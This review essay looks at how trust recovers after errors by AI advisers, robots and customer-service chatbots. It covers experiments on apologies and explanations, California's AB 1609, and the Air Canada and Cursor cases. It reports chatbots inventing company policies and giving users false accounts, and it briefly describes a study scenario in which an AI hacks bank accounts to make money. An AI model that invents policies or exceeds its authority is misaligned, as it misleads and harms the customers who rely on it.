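Some studies have compared explanations with apologies directly. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people pairs of chatbot responses, each containing an error, an apology and a resolution. The apology used a stock phrase, explained the error or expressed empathy. The errors were factual mistakes, made-up information and biased answers.

People generally preferred apologies that explained the error. After a biased answer, they preferred an empathetic apology because it acknowledged the emotional impact. When the AI had made something up, they had no clear preference, although they considered the error serious. This lack of a clear preference matters for deployers because invented policies and sources are among the errors that cause users the most trouble. An explanation such as "I made that up because I had no information" is accurate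 but gives users little help in predicting when it will happen again.

Preferring a chatbot's apology is different from trusting the chatbot. Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche came closer to measuring behaviour in a 2026 article in *Information Systems Frontiers*, which TU Dortmund summarises. After a simulated failure, a conversational agent used either human-like repairs, such as an apology or a follow-up question, or repairs borrowed from research on explainable AI. The latter included local explanations, which give the reasons for a particular answer, and counterfactual options, which show what the user could change to get a different one. Among the 261 participants, stated trust was similar for both kinds of repair, but explanations led to more actual continued use.

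In the *AI & Society* experiments, too, participants' reliance differed between the AI and the human expert, but their confidence did not. So a questionnaire alone would have made the difference between the conditions seem unimportant in both studies. Explanations may have led to more use because they are more practical. A customer who learns that the chatbot misread an order number knows what to type next, whereas an apology doesn't tell them what to do.

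Whether an AI admits a mistake may matter more than how it does so. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model chat assistant. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it pointed out its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and pointing them out early tended to work better.

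### A model update, in words

If users distrust machines because they think their faults are permanent, the obvious response is to tell users that the machine has changed. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared this message with an apology, a promise, a denial and no message.

The 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified pictures. Half saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a circle, so people could catch the AI's mistakes. The others were obscure animals or invented shapes with names like "Tenectus", so people had to rely mostly on the AI. The simulated AI was set to be right on eight of the first ten pictures, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. The repair message appeared before the last ten, and participants rated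 their trust on a seven-point scale after each set.

During the bad spell, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The table shows each message's estimated effect on final trust, compared with no message. The figures for apology and denial were calculated by subtraction from the comparisons that Pareek and colleagues report.

| Message before the last ten pictures | Shapes | Animals |
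|---|---|---|
| The model has been updated | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise to do better | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update message restored about as much trust as the run of errors had removed, and final trust in that group exceeded its starting level. The update message did significantly better than no message, a promise or a denial. Pareek and colleagues also call the apology effective, but they report that it did significantly better only than denial. Its gain over no message was about 0.3 points, with 30 people in each group. That result is closer to the weak effect of the plain apology in the *AI & Society* experiments than the paper's summary suggests.

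A promise and an update both imply that the AI will do better in future, yet the promise achieved nothing. Participants' comments suggest why. One distrusted the promise because "I assumed it was doing its best already", which is the belief in fixed ability that the *AI & Society* paper proposes. A new model avoids this problem because users don't have to believe that the old one will try harder. Pareek and colleagues suggest that an update also lets users attribute the errors to a faulty algorithm or faulty training data, which the researchers class as external causes. Most people would probably consider an AI's algorithm part of the AI, though, and it may matter more that the cause, wherever it lay, is now gone.

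The update was not real, however. Participants read a message, waited six seconds, and then used a simulation whose accuracy rose by the same amount in every group. The experiment therefore measured the effect of announcing a fix just as performance recovered. It did not test an announcement followed by more errors, which is the case a deployer should worry about. The AI was right eight times in ten both at the start and at the end, so trust above the starting level cannot have come from better answers.

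In the same experiment, people used the AI's answers about familiar pictures, which they could check, to judge its answers about unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted its answer about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when it had just identified a familiar one correctly as when it had just made a mistake. Someone who accepted half of these answers after a mistake would accept about 61% after a correct answer. One silly, visible error can therefore reduce trust in a system even in areas where it does well.

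### Second and third mistakes

Robots' apologies have had mixed results, even for a first error, when there is no past record to contradict the apology. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three earlier studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it damaged trust.

The same two researchers later studied repeated mistakes. They gave 240 people a robot partner that sometimes picked the wrong box. After its mistakes the robot apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to do better. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* describes people as less forgiving after multiple mistakes, and after three, none of the four responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that apologies, explanations and promises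 become less effective at restoring belief in a robot's ability and integrity as violations add up.

The robot lost perceived integrity even though picking the wrong box is a failure of competence. By its third error, it had already said twice that it was sorry or would improve, without doing better. Repeated errors can make a competence violation look more like a broken promise, as may have happened with Uber's riders.

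Promising to improve is risky if the robot may fail again. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another experiment they cite, by Nesset and colleagues, the robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure.

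Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people, mostly students and university staff, each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding the piece. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw all three kinds.

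The robot's response also varied, and each person saw all three versions once. In one, the robot said nothing. In another, it apologised vaguely, saying that something might have gone wrong and asking the person to fix it if necessary. In the third, it apologised for the specific error. After a failed grasp, for instance, it said that it had not fully closed its gripper, apologised and tried again.

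Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and changed little after the second and third. Differences between the two study designs could explain why this appears to conflict with the box-picking result. In this study, participants had been warned to expect minor errors, an error-free puzzle followed each of the first two failures, and nobody heard the same apology three times. Tabatabaei and colleagues also note that Nesset's group found the steepest fall after the first failure. Both results are compatible with trust never returning to its initial level, because trust can stop falling without recovering.

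After the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, either apology produced significantly higher trust than silence. The specific apology, which came with a correction, did not reliably produce more trust than the vague one, which left the person to fix the error. This is surprising because earlier robot studies found that detailed explanations worked better than generic ones and that robots regained more trust when they corrected their own mistakes. Perhaps, with failures this easy to see and fix, people mainly needed to know who should act next. After one silent failure, a participant reported, "I didn't know what I should do next". Another said the misplaced piece made them think they were reading the puzzle wrongly.

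After the robot froze, none of the responses significantly affected trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people had taken the pause for normal processing, and that calling it a failure made things worse. The food-delivery study found such an effect for small delays, but the differences between responses in the robot study were too small to support the claim.

In this study, varied failures lowered ratings of the robot's intelligence more than one repeated fault did after the second failure, but they did not significantly lower trust ratings. Varied failures might still do more harm to trust, because they suggest that the whole machine is unreliable. With 18 people in one group and 36 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A larger study would be useful because language models fail in varied ways. A user who has learned to check an assistant's dates will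 not catch an invented quotation that way.

### Minutes, not months

Most of this evidence covers less than an hour. Pareek and colleagues' participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey and saw ten pictures after the repair message. The robot puzzles took about half an hour, and participants last rated their trust straight after the final failure. The box-picking robot made its three mistakes within one task, and Kim and Song's agent could win back trust only in the remaining rounds of a game. The *AI & Society* experiments compared reliance before and after the apology, and Ashktorab and colleagues asked people to judge exchanges that they had no reason to continue. Konopka and Wiesche measured continued use, but within an online experiment.

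In the Uber results, an apology without a coupon appeared harmless after a week but slightly harmful after three months. A laboratory study that ended after 14 minutes could not have detected such a change in either direction. Its participants also had little to lose when the AI misidentified a ptarmigan, and they did not have to decide the next day whether to use it again.

A few studies have followed people for longer, though they looked at ordinary use rather than apologies. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one by Alzahrani and colleagues, in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another, by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. The systems had not improved, but their users had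 learned what the mistakes looked like, which people in a 14-minute experiment hardly have time to do. Algorithm aversion may therefore be partly a reaction of new users, and deployers may do more for lasting trust by helping users recognise the system's typical errors than by perfecting its apologies.

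## Customer-service chatbots: who should put the mistake right

In the experiments on AI advisers and robots, the machine that made the mistake usually also apologised for it. A company with a customer-service chatbot can instead pass the complaint to an employee. The chatbot or the employee can then respond with words, money or both. Marketing researchers have tested these choices by adapting complaint experiments from human customer service and varying who replies.

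Most of these experiments measure how well people accept a chatbot that repairs a failure AI did not cause. For example, a parcel arrives scratched or a hotel employee is rude, and the customer complains to a chatbot or a person. Only a few studies look at chatbots that made the mistake themselves.

### Words or money

Researchers divide remedies into symbolic recovery, such as an apology or explanation, and economic recovery, such as a refund or voucher. *Who did what and when?* (Zhu, Zhang and Wu, 2023) compared chatbots with employees in two experiments. Participants were less satisfied and less willing to return when a chatbot handled the recovery, and the gap was larger for symbolic than for economic recovery. According to a table of earlier research in *The feeling skills gap* (Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot did as well as the employee when the remedy was economic.

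Two kinds of perceived justice statistically accounted for this pattern. One was interactional justice, which is unsurprising because an apology is part of how a company treats the customer personally. The other was distributive justice, the fairness of the outcome. Gelbrich and Roschk's idea that an apology restores some lost face may explain why. A machine's apology may restore less because nobody had to humble themselves to make it, whereas a refund has the same value whoever sends it.

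Zhu and colleagues also found that a chatbot's symbolic recovery did less badly when it was immediate than when it was delayed. Carrilho and colleagues summarise a study by Zaki and Al-Romeedy in which symbolic recovery by an AI raised forgiveness when customers had time to spare but lowered it when they were in a hurry. Someone about to miss a flight, for example, needs a seat and may resent having to read an apology first.

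Hospitality researchers found a similar division of labour between people and robots. Nguyen, Nguyen and Hancer (2026) summarise their 2025 experiment in *When Robots Say Sorry*. The experiment used imagined service failures to compare a mostly human team, a mostly robot team, and one in which both played a large part. According to *The New Frontline*, from the University of Central Florida (UCF), each team gave either a social apology, with empathy and an explanation, or an economic one, with compensation. Robots could lead the recovery effectively, especially with an economic apology, while human involvement strengthened a social one. Neither summary gives the size of these effects. No robot worked alone in the experiment, so it does not show whether a hotel could leave the recovery entirely to a robot.

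At Uber, only the coupons helped later spending. If that also holds for AI errors, coupons have the better evidence of a lasting effect, and a chatbot can offer them almost as well as a human agent can.

Adding money does not always close the gap between AI and human agents, though. Carrilho and colleagues asked 130 Portuguese participants to imagine that a household appliance had arrived with deep scratches and that they had phoned the retailer. "Mario", who was either a voice AI or a human agent, apologised, explained, arranged a replacement within two hours and added a €15 gift card. Average satisfaction was 5.87 out of 7 with the AI and 6.39 with the human, a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. Stated loyalty was 5.42 with the AI and 6.16 with the human, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

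A second experiment, with 132 Americans who could also listen to a recording of Mario's lines, produced a similar gap in satisfaction of about 0.4 standard deviations. The evidence was weaker for intention to buy again, which participants rated at 6.82 out of 9 after the AI and 7.31 after the human. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Willingness to recommend the company did not differ significantly.

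This result need not contradict that of Zhu and colleagues. Everyone received an apology as well as a gift card, so the gift card may have been equally welcome from either agent and the gap may have come from the apology. A third experiment, with 308 people in Portugal, supports this reading. The AI did worse when the task called for social and emotional skills, but not when it called for technical ones. However, that experiment measured how much the company seemed to care about customers' needs rather than customer satisfaction.

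Carrilho and colleagues attribute the AI's lower scores to a lack of perceived empathy, which accounted for them statistically. But one question was whether Mario "tries to put himself in the 'customer's shoes'". Anyone who thinks software cannot try to do anything would give a low score here, however well the call went.

### What the customer has lost

The kind of loss a customer suffers can matter as much as the remedy. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?*, a 2026 paper, separates utilitarian losses, such as money, goods or time, from symbolic losses, such as respect or status. It reports three experiments with 1,755 usable responses from Chinese participants, who imagined a failure, read that a chatbot or an employee had handled their complaint, and rated their forgiveness on a seven-point scale.

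| Experiment | Failure | Employee | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (240 people) | Damaged luggage | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Hotel | Poor attitude from staff | 4.24 | 3.53 |
| Taxi (520 people) | Facilities unavailable | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| Taxi | Passenger's needs ignored | 4.79 | 3.86 |
| Takeaway (995 people) | Free item missing | 4.47 | 4.71 |
| Takeaway | Paid item missing | 4.48 | 3.69 |
| Takeaway | Impatient seller | 4.57 | 3.45 |
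| Takeaway | Rude seller | 4.12 | 3.29 |

After every symbolic loss, people forgave more when an employee replied than when the chatbot did, by roughly 0.6 to 1 standard deviation. After the hotel and taxi failures that caused a utilitarian loss, who replied made almost no difference. When a free item was missing, people forgave slightly more if the chatbot replied. The paper reports that difference as not significant, although the printed test statistic (F = 5.73) would normally be significant at the 5% level.

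The takeaway experiment also varied severity, with a missing paid item counting as a severe utilitarian loss. In that case, the employee scored 0.79 points higher than the chatbot. Forgiveness after an employee's reply was almost the same whether the missing item was free or paid for, but after a chatbot's reply it was a full point lower for the paid item. People seem to accept a chatbot for trivial problems but want a person when they have lost something they paid for.

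A missing takeaway dish is a small harm compared with a misquoted refund rule that costs a customer hundreds of dollars. If the chatbot's disadvantage appears even with small losses, it probably remains with larger ones, but none of these experiments tested larger losses.

The taxi experiment also examined why people forgave. After a symbolic loss, participants rated the employee's emotional support at 4.86 and the chatbot's at 3.55, while ratings of responsiveness did not differ reliably. But participants saw screenshots of finished conversations and never waited for a reply, so their ratings could not reflect that a real chatbot often answers sooner than a person can.

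### Explanations, repairs and whose fault it was

The split between words and money may be too coarse. In *Service recovery by AI or human agents*, Fürst, Trißler and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with videos of simulated customer chats in financial services and healthcare. Participants preferred an AI agent for an explanation but a human for an apology, although both are verbal responses. They also preferred the AI for monetary redress but a human for functional redress, which fixes the service itself.

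This conflicts with the earlier results in two ways. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, chatbots at best matched employees, whereas these AI agents did better than humans on some remedies. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* also recommends chatbots for mild practical losses, but the preference for a human in functional redress suggests that people do not always want a machine to fix a practical problem. The studies differ in industry, country and outcome, any of which could explain the disagreement. Fürst and colleagues attribute their results to perceived trustworthiness, or how competent, well-meaning and honest each agent seemed in the situation.

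They also found that people preferred the AI when the customer had caused the failure and a human when the company had. Perhaps people find it less embarrassing to hear about their own mistake from a machine. A chatbot's wrong answer is normally the company's failure, so this finding favours having a person handle most of the errors that concern deployers.

The result on explanations is the opposite, and it fits Konopka and Wiesche's finding on continued use. It might make sense for the chatbot to explain which rule it got wrong and send the refund at once, and for an employee to apologise and sort out the booking. Among these experiments, only the hospitality study had people and machines share the work, and it used robots rather than chatbots.

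### When readers learn that an AI wrote the reply

A company can also use AI to write the apology without telling the customer. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether customers know. They collected 18 real complaints about food deliveries in China and the UK, along with the merchants' replies, and had an AI write a second reply to each complaint. They then showed 180 people three complaints each, with one reply per complaint. Most participants were young adults, and 63% were in China. They rated each reply before and after learning whether the merchant or the AI had written it.

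Before the disclosure, participants were satisfied with a larger share of the AI's replies than of the merchants'. The shares were 70% and 59% for interactional justice, 66% and 55% for the apology, and 70% and 58% for redress.

The comparison was uneven, however. Several merchants had denied the problem or made excuses, and one had told a customer who vomited after a meal to call a hotline. The AI answered that complaint by offering a refund and medical compensation. Its prompt also listed the qualities participants would rate, and nobody had to pay what it promised. A chatbot serving real customers may cause a second failure if it offers money without authority, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misstated a refund rule.

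The ratings after disclosure bear on honesty, because the wording of each reply stayed the same and only the reader's knowledge changed. Hao and colleagues' own tests give little support to their argument that an apology which seems adequate from a human "suddenly reads as hollow" when readers attribute it to AI. They compared ratings before and after disclosure on eight measures for each type of author, making 16 comparisons. Ratings of the AI's apologies did not change significantly (p = 0.35). For the AI's replies, only procedural justice changed significantly (p = 0.03), and distributive justice was borderline (p = 0.05). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 comparisons.

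The changes were clearer for the human replies. Their ratings shifted significantly on four measures, including the apology (p = 0.002) and interactional justice (p = 0.004), and satisfaction with them rose. Readers seem to have raised their ratings of people more than they lowered their ratings of the AI. The paper also concludes that disclosure does the most harm in emotionally charged complaints, but the reported tests combine those complaints with routine ones.

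Disclosure may still do harm. People who have just scored a reply may be reluctant to change the score, which could hide a real penalty. In phone-call experiments by Carrilho and colleagues, where separate groups knew from the start whether Mario was an AI, the AI scored lower for the same service. But according to their table, a 2024 study by Van der Goot and colleagues found that disclosing that an agent was a chatbot had no significant effect on how human it seemed, and that participants cared more about getting help and a refund.

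Hiding the AI's authorship therefore spares a deployer a modest loss at most, and creates a larger risk that customers will find out later and feel deceived.

### Chatbots that caused the problem

In *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure*, Rese and Witthohn (2025) asked 300 German participants to imagine an exchange in which a chatbot failed and then either repaired the failure itself or did not. Recovery significantly raised satisfaction with the chatbot and made it seem warmer and more competent. The experiment did not include a human agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether an employee would have done better.

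It also measured satisfaction with the chatbot, whereas Carrilho and colleagues asked about loyalty to the company. A customer's views of the two can differ. An employee who handles a complaint well may win back trust in the company, but the customer still doesn't know whether the chatbot will give the same wrong answer again.

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an August 2026 study of false advice from shopping assistants, led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then gave 590 people in 15 European countries a scenario in which an assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information. The average score for violated expectations was 4.48 after the false recommendation and 2.18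 after the accurate one.

The more strongly the assistant had violated people's expectations, the more checking and scepticism they reported, the lower they rated its competence and the more they adjusted their trust. Those who adjusted their trust more were less inclined to keep using the assistant or buy the product. Once the statistical model included this adjustment, the false recommendation had no significant direct effect on those intentions. This is a commercial loss for a retailer, but it is sensible for a shopper who has seen an invented specification to check the next one.

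The interviewees generally thought apologies and broad explanations were less useful than changes that would prevent another false answer. The researchers suggest having the assistant check approved product records before it answers, disclose uncertainty and give access to human help. They did not test these measures against each other. Some participants saw a notice about the system, but it did not significantly reduce the effect of a false answer on expectations.

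Like the other experiments here, this one relied on imagined events. Participants read, watched or heard a scenario and answered questions once. Carrilho and colleagues report lower "behavioral loyalty", meaning less agreement with statements such as "I will continue to purchase from this company". But participants knew the retailer only from the scenario, and none of them waited for a refund, found out whether it arrived, or used the chatbot again the following month. The experiments measure satisfaction and intentions just after a recovery. A chatbot's disadvantage could shrink or grow as customers learn whether the company kept its word.

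### California's fifteen-minute rule

From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will require large companies to offer customers a handover to a person. Much like the researchers, the office of the law's sponsor, Assemblymember Zbur (2026), argued that automated systems handle routine requests efficiently but often struggle when a case needs judgment, flexibility or empathy.

The final text, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 1609* page (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and customers whose account address is in California. During regular business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a human wherever they provide customer service. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to set a specific time within one business day for a person to call or connect.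 After the connection, they must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour.

The law also forbids these businesses to present a chatbot as human and requires them to disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. This rule concerns chatbots that customers interact with, so it appears not to cover an employee who sends an apology drafted by an AI.

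The duty is less strict than the 15-minute limit suggests. A company makes a good-faith effort if it adopts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and companies need not add a channel they did not already offer on 1 January 2027. Emergencies, outages and unforeseen events beyond a company's control excuse noncompliance.

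Several kinds of organisation or communication are exempt:

- hospitals, for communications about care, billing and related administration
- consumer reporting agencies
- telecommunications and water services that comply with certain state utility rules
- lines reserved for employees or for dealings between organisations

The law's definition of "services" also leaves out those that offer a free option alongside a paid one, which seems to exclude many AI assistants. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

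PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handover to a human into their AI service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk's pricing change removes one small reason for a company to keep a frustrated customer talking to the chatbot.

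The experiments support a right to reach a person, especially after rudeness or a serious loss. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* recommends using software to sort complaints by type and send those containing words such as "humiliating" to employees, with a visible button for human help in case the software sorts a complaint wrongly. California relies on the customer's request alone, which seems the better safeguard because a classifier is more likely than the customer to misjudge how much the failure hurt.

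Rese and Witthohn cite work by Huang and Dootson, who found that customers reacted less emotionally to a chatbot's failure when they learned early on that a human was available. But the law does not require the chatbot to mention this at the start. Under AB 1609, a company complies if the customer can ask for a person through an ordinary command or menu.

The law also doesn't require that the person be able to fix the mistake. The human Mario could replace the appliance and issue a gift card, but an employee who meets California's definition might have no authority to give refunds. The experiments also compared a chatbot and a person who replied equally quickly, while a customer in California may have to choose between a chatbot now and a person tomorrow. A chatbot that refunds at once could well be the better choice for a small loss.

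The right to be transferred to a person also helps only customers who know something has gone wrong. Someone who believes a refund rule the chatbot invented has no reason to ask for a transfer.

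## Air Canada and Cursor: two chatbots that misstated company policy

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot misstated a refund rule to Jake Moffatt, who believed it. He also spoke to an employee by phone, but the call did not reveal the mistake. The airline later admitted the error but refused to pay. In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, invented a rule about logins. Anysphere disowned the rule within hours, and one of its founders apologised.

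### Air Canada admits the error but keeps the money

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal set out the facts of the first case in its small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On the day their grandmother died, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The site's chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel.

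Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether passengers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount the day before flying home.

Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails until February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link in its answer, and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, but Moffatt did not accept it.

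Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline called the chatbot responsible for its own statements. In the decision, however, this is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

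Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The prices listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. The tribunal made two addition errors of $10, both in the airline's favour.)

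Nobody asked Moffatt to rate the airline's fairness, so we can only score its response on perceived justice by guessing how most customers would have felt. The outcome scores badly because the coupon was worth less than a third of the loss and was useful only to someone willing to fly with Air Canada again. The process also scores badly because it took almost three months to get an admission and almost fifteen to get an order for payment. Personal treatment was mixed. The representative admitted the mistake and mentioned a fix, but also pointed to the link, which implied that a grieving customer should have checked.

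Gelbrich and Roschk found that satisfaction with complaint handling depends mainly on the outcome, so a kinder email from Air Canada would probably not have satisfied the customer. The payment covered most of the loss, but it gave other customers little reason to trust the airline because a tribunal had to order it.

### Cursor disowns its bot's rule

Cursor's software logged some users out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support for help and got an email from "Sam", an AI bot. The email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Fortune. No such policy existed, but the email described the limit as "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reports.

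The user posted about the reply on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many programmers work on more than one computer, and the reply angered them. Cursor answered on Reddit three hours later, according to dev.ua.

Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces posts by Cursor co-founder Michael Truell. "We have no such policy", he wrote on Reddit, adding that users were free to work on several machines. He said the email was an incorrect answer from "a front-line AI support bot", apologised for the confusion, and said the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. On Hacker News he apologised again and said that the security change had caused the logouts, that Cursor had refunded the user, and that it now labelled AI replies to support emails.

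This response does better on all three kinds of justice. The customer got a refund, and everyone kept the right to use several devices. A founder apologised and explained. The process was quick, but only after the complaint became public. A customer who had just replied to Sam might have waited much longer.

Truell's explanation covered the logouts but not why the bot had invented a rule. The label doesn't make the bot more accurate, but it helps users decide how far to rely on it. Someone who gets a surprising rule from a labelled bot knows to ask for confirmation before cancelling or paying, but this works only if a person is available to confirm it. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a complaint on Cursor's own forum, a customer disputing a charge of more than $2,000 mentions emails from "Sam AI" and describes a loop of automated or templated replies without meaningful human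 review. This is one side of one dispute, but it shows how customers can know they are dealing with a bot and still not get their problem resolved.

Cursor had less to lose than Air Canada by siding with its customers, so its response doesn't necessarily mean it cared more about them. Air Canada's chatbot promised something better than the real policy, so honouring its answer would have cost the airline money. Cursor's bot promised something worse, so correcting it pleased customers and cost the company one refund. The Uber experiment suggests that an apology is more convincing when it costs the firm something, and Cursor's cost very little. A company faces a harder test when its bot is too generous. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer's chatbot that offered a customer enough for his BMW to pay off his loan. The dealer soon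 phoned to withdraw the offer.

### How many customers left Cursor

The evidence on cancellations is thin. Fortune mentions reports of users cancelling, eWeek says some threatened to, and dev.ua says several announced on Reddit that they had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* has "Leading to Subscription Cancellations" in its title. None of these sources gives a count, and the Reddit posts don't prove that the users cancelled.

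According to dev.ua, users who announced that they were cancelling Cursor gave the invented rule as their reason. They thought the product no longer worked on two computers. Truell's correction removed that reason for leaving, but users still had reason to distrust a company whose bot makes things up. Counting how many returned, and checking whether they later believed Cursor's support emails, would help to separate the two reasons.

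Cursor's later success doesn't show whether the error did lasting damage to customers' trust. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, described the company eight months later as a $29 billion startup whose AI help desk handled 80% of its employees' support tickets. The help desk shows that Cursor's managers trusted AI support, but it served employees rather than customers. A fast-growing company can also lose some customers' trust and still gain new customers faster than it loses old ones.

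### Blaming the algorithm or the firm

Air Canada's legal argument separated the company from its chatbot, and customers may partly do the same on their own. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) ran eight experiments on how people respond to a brand after an error that harms customers or violates their expectations of it. People responded less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. Some of the experiments measured behaviour, including a donation to charity, as well as opinions.

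Srinivasan and Abi explain this through perceived agency, or how capable something seems of intending and acting. People see less agency in an algorithm than in a person, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and respond less harshly to the brand. The last step is questionable because the brand chose to use the algorithm, and the algorithm's inability to intend harm doesn't excuse a company that failed to test it.

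This result need not contradict algorithm aversion, which concerns whether people choose to use an algorithm themselves. Srinivasan and Abi asked how people felt about a brand that had chosen to use one on their behalf. A passenger could reasonably stop believing an airline's chatbot and still book with the airline.

The advantage for algorithms was weaker when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a subjective task, or interacted with customers. Support chatbots interact with customers, and Cursor's also had a human name. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns that companies that give a program a name and a personality should take more care to prevent errors and plan how to respond to them.

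Cursor's users had an extra reason to be annoyed. They first thought an employee was telling them about a deliberate company policy. When they learned that software had made the rule up, they no longer had a policy to resent, but some complained about the lack of transparency. In the terms of the trust-repair experiments, a failure of competence had led them to question the company's integrity. The label on later emails addressed that complaint more directly than the apology did.

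Srinivasan also advises firms to publicise it when technology supervises their algorithms, because people responded less negatively in that case, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021). Brooks quotes her as adding that firms with human supervisors may do better not to publicise that. Following this advice may protect the brand, but it is poor advice if the aim is calibrated trust, because customers deciding how far to rely on a chatbot's answer would benefit from knowing whether anybody reviews it.

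### Where blame goes when the AI cannot take it

Newer experiments show that how much people blame an AI depends on who else they can blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on blame, causality and foreseeability, but the story included no company they could blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found the opposite when a person and an AI shared responsibility for an error as teammates. People held the human more responsible, even when they were that human themselves.

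When asked, participants in *Who's Sorry Now*, the comparison of chatbot apologies, also divided "the system" into the code, the programmer and the company. They named made-up information as the kind of error most likely to make them stop using the chatbot. Customers may therefore abandon a bot that invents a policy, even if they blame the code.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Moffatt's case. Acting as jurors, 199 American participants each judged two of four cases in which generative AI had caused unintended harm: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. They first divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, they divided it again between the other three.

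In the first round, 36% of the mock jurors blamed the AI itself. If they had seen it as merely the deployer's tool, they should then have moved all of that blame to the deployer. But in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, they moved some of the blame to the victim or the user. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on how one calculates the shift.

Such shifts can cost a victim money. Suppose a jury in Moffatt's case had put 20% of the fault on Moffatt for not following the link. Comparative negligence, which reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, would have cut the $650.88 to $520.70. Under contributory negligence, a stricter rule that denies compensation to a victim who is even partly at fault, Moffatt would have received nothing. Rivers avoided both outcomes by finding that Moffatt had acted reasonably.

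Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that the victim can collect the full award from whichever of them can pay. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but it would not restore the part of the award that victims lose when blame shifts to them.

When a deployer says "the AI made a mistake", the statement is true and may soften customers' anger, but it can also leave some of them wondering whether they should have known better. Truell's wording was better in this respect. He blamed the bot for the answer, but said "we" when he explained that the policy did not exist and described the security change, and he did not suggest that anyone should have checked.

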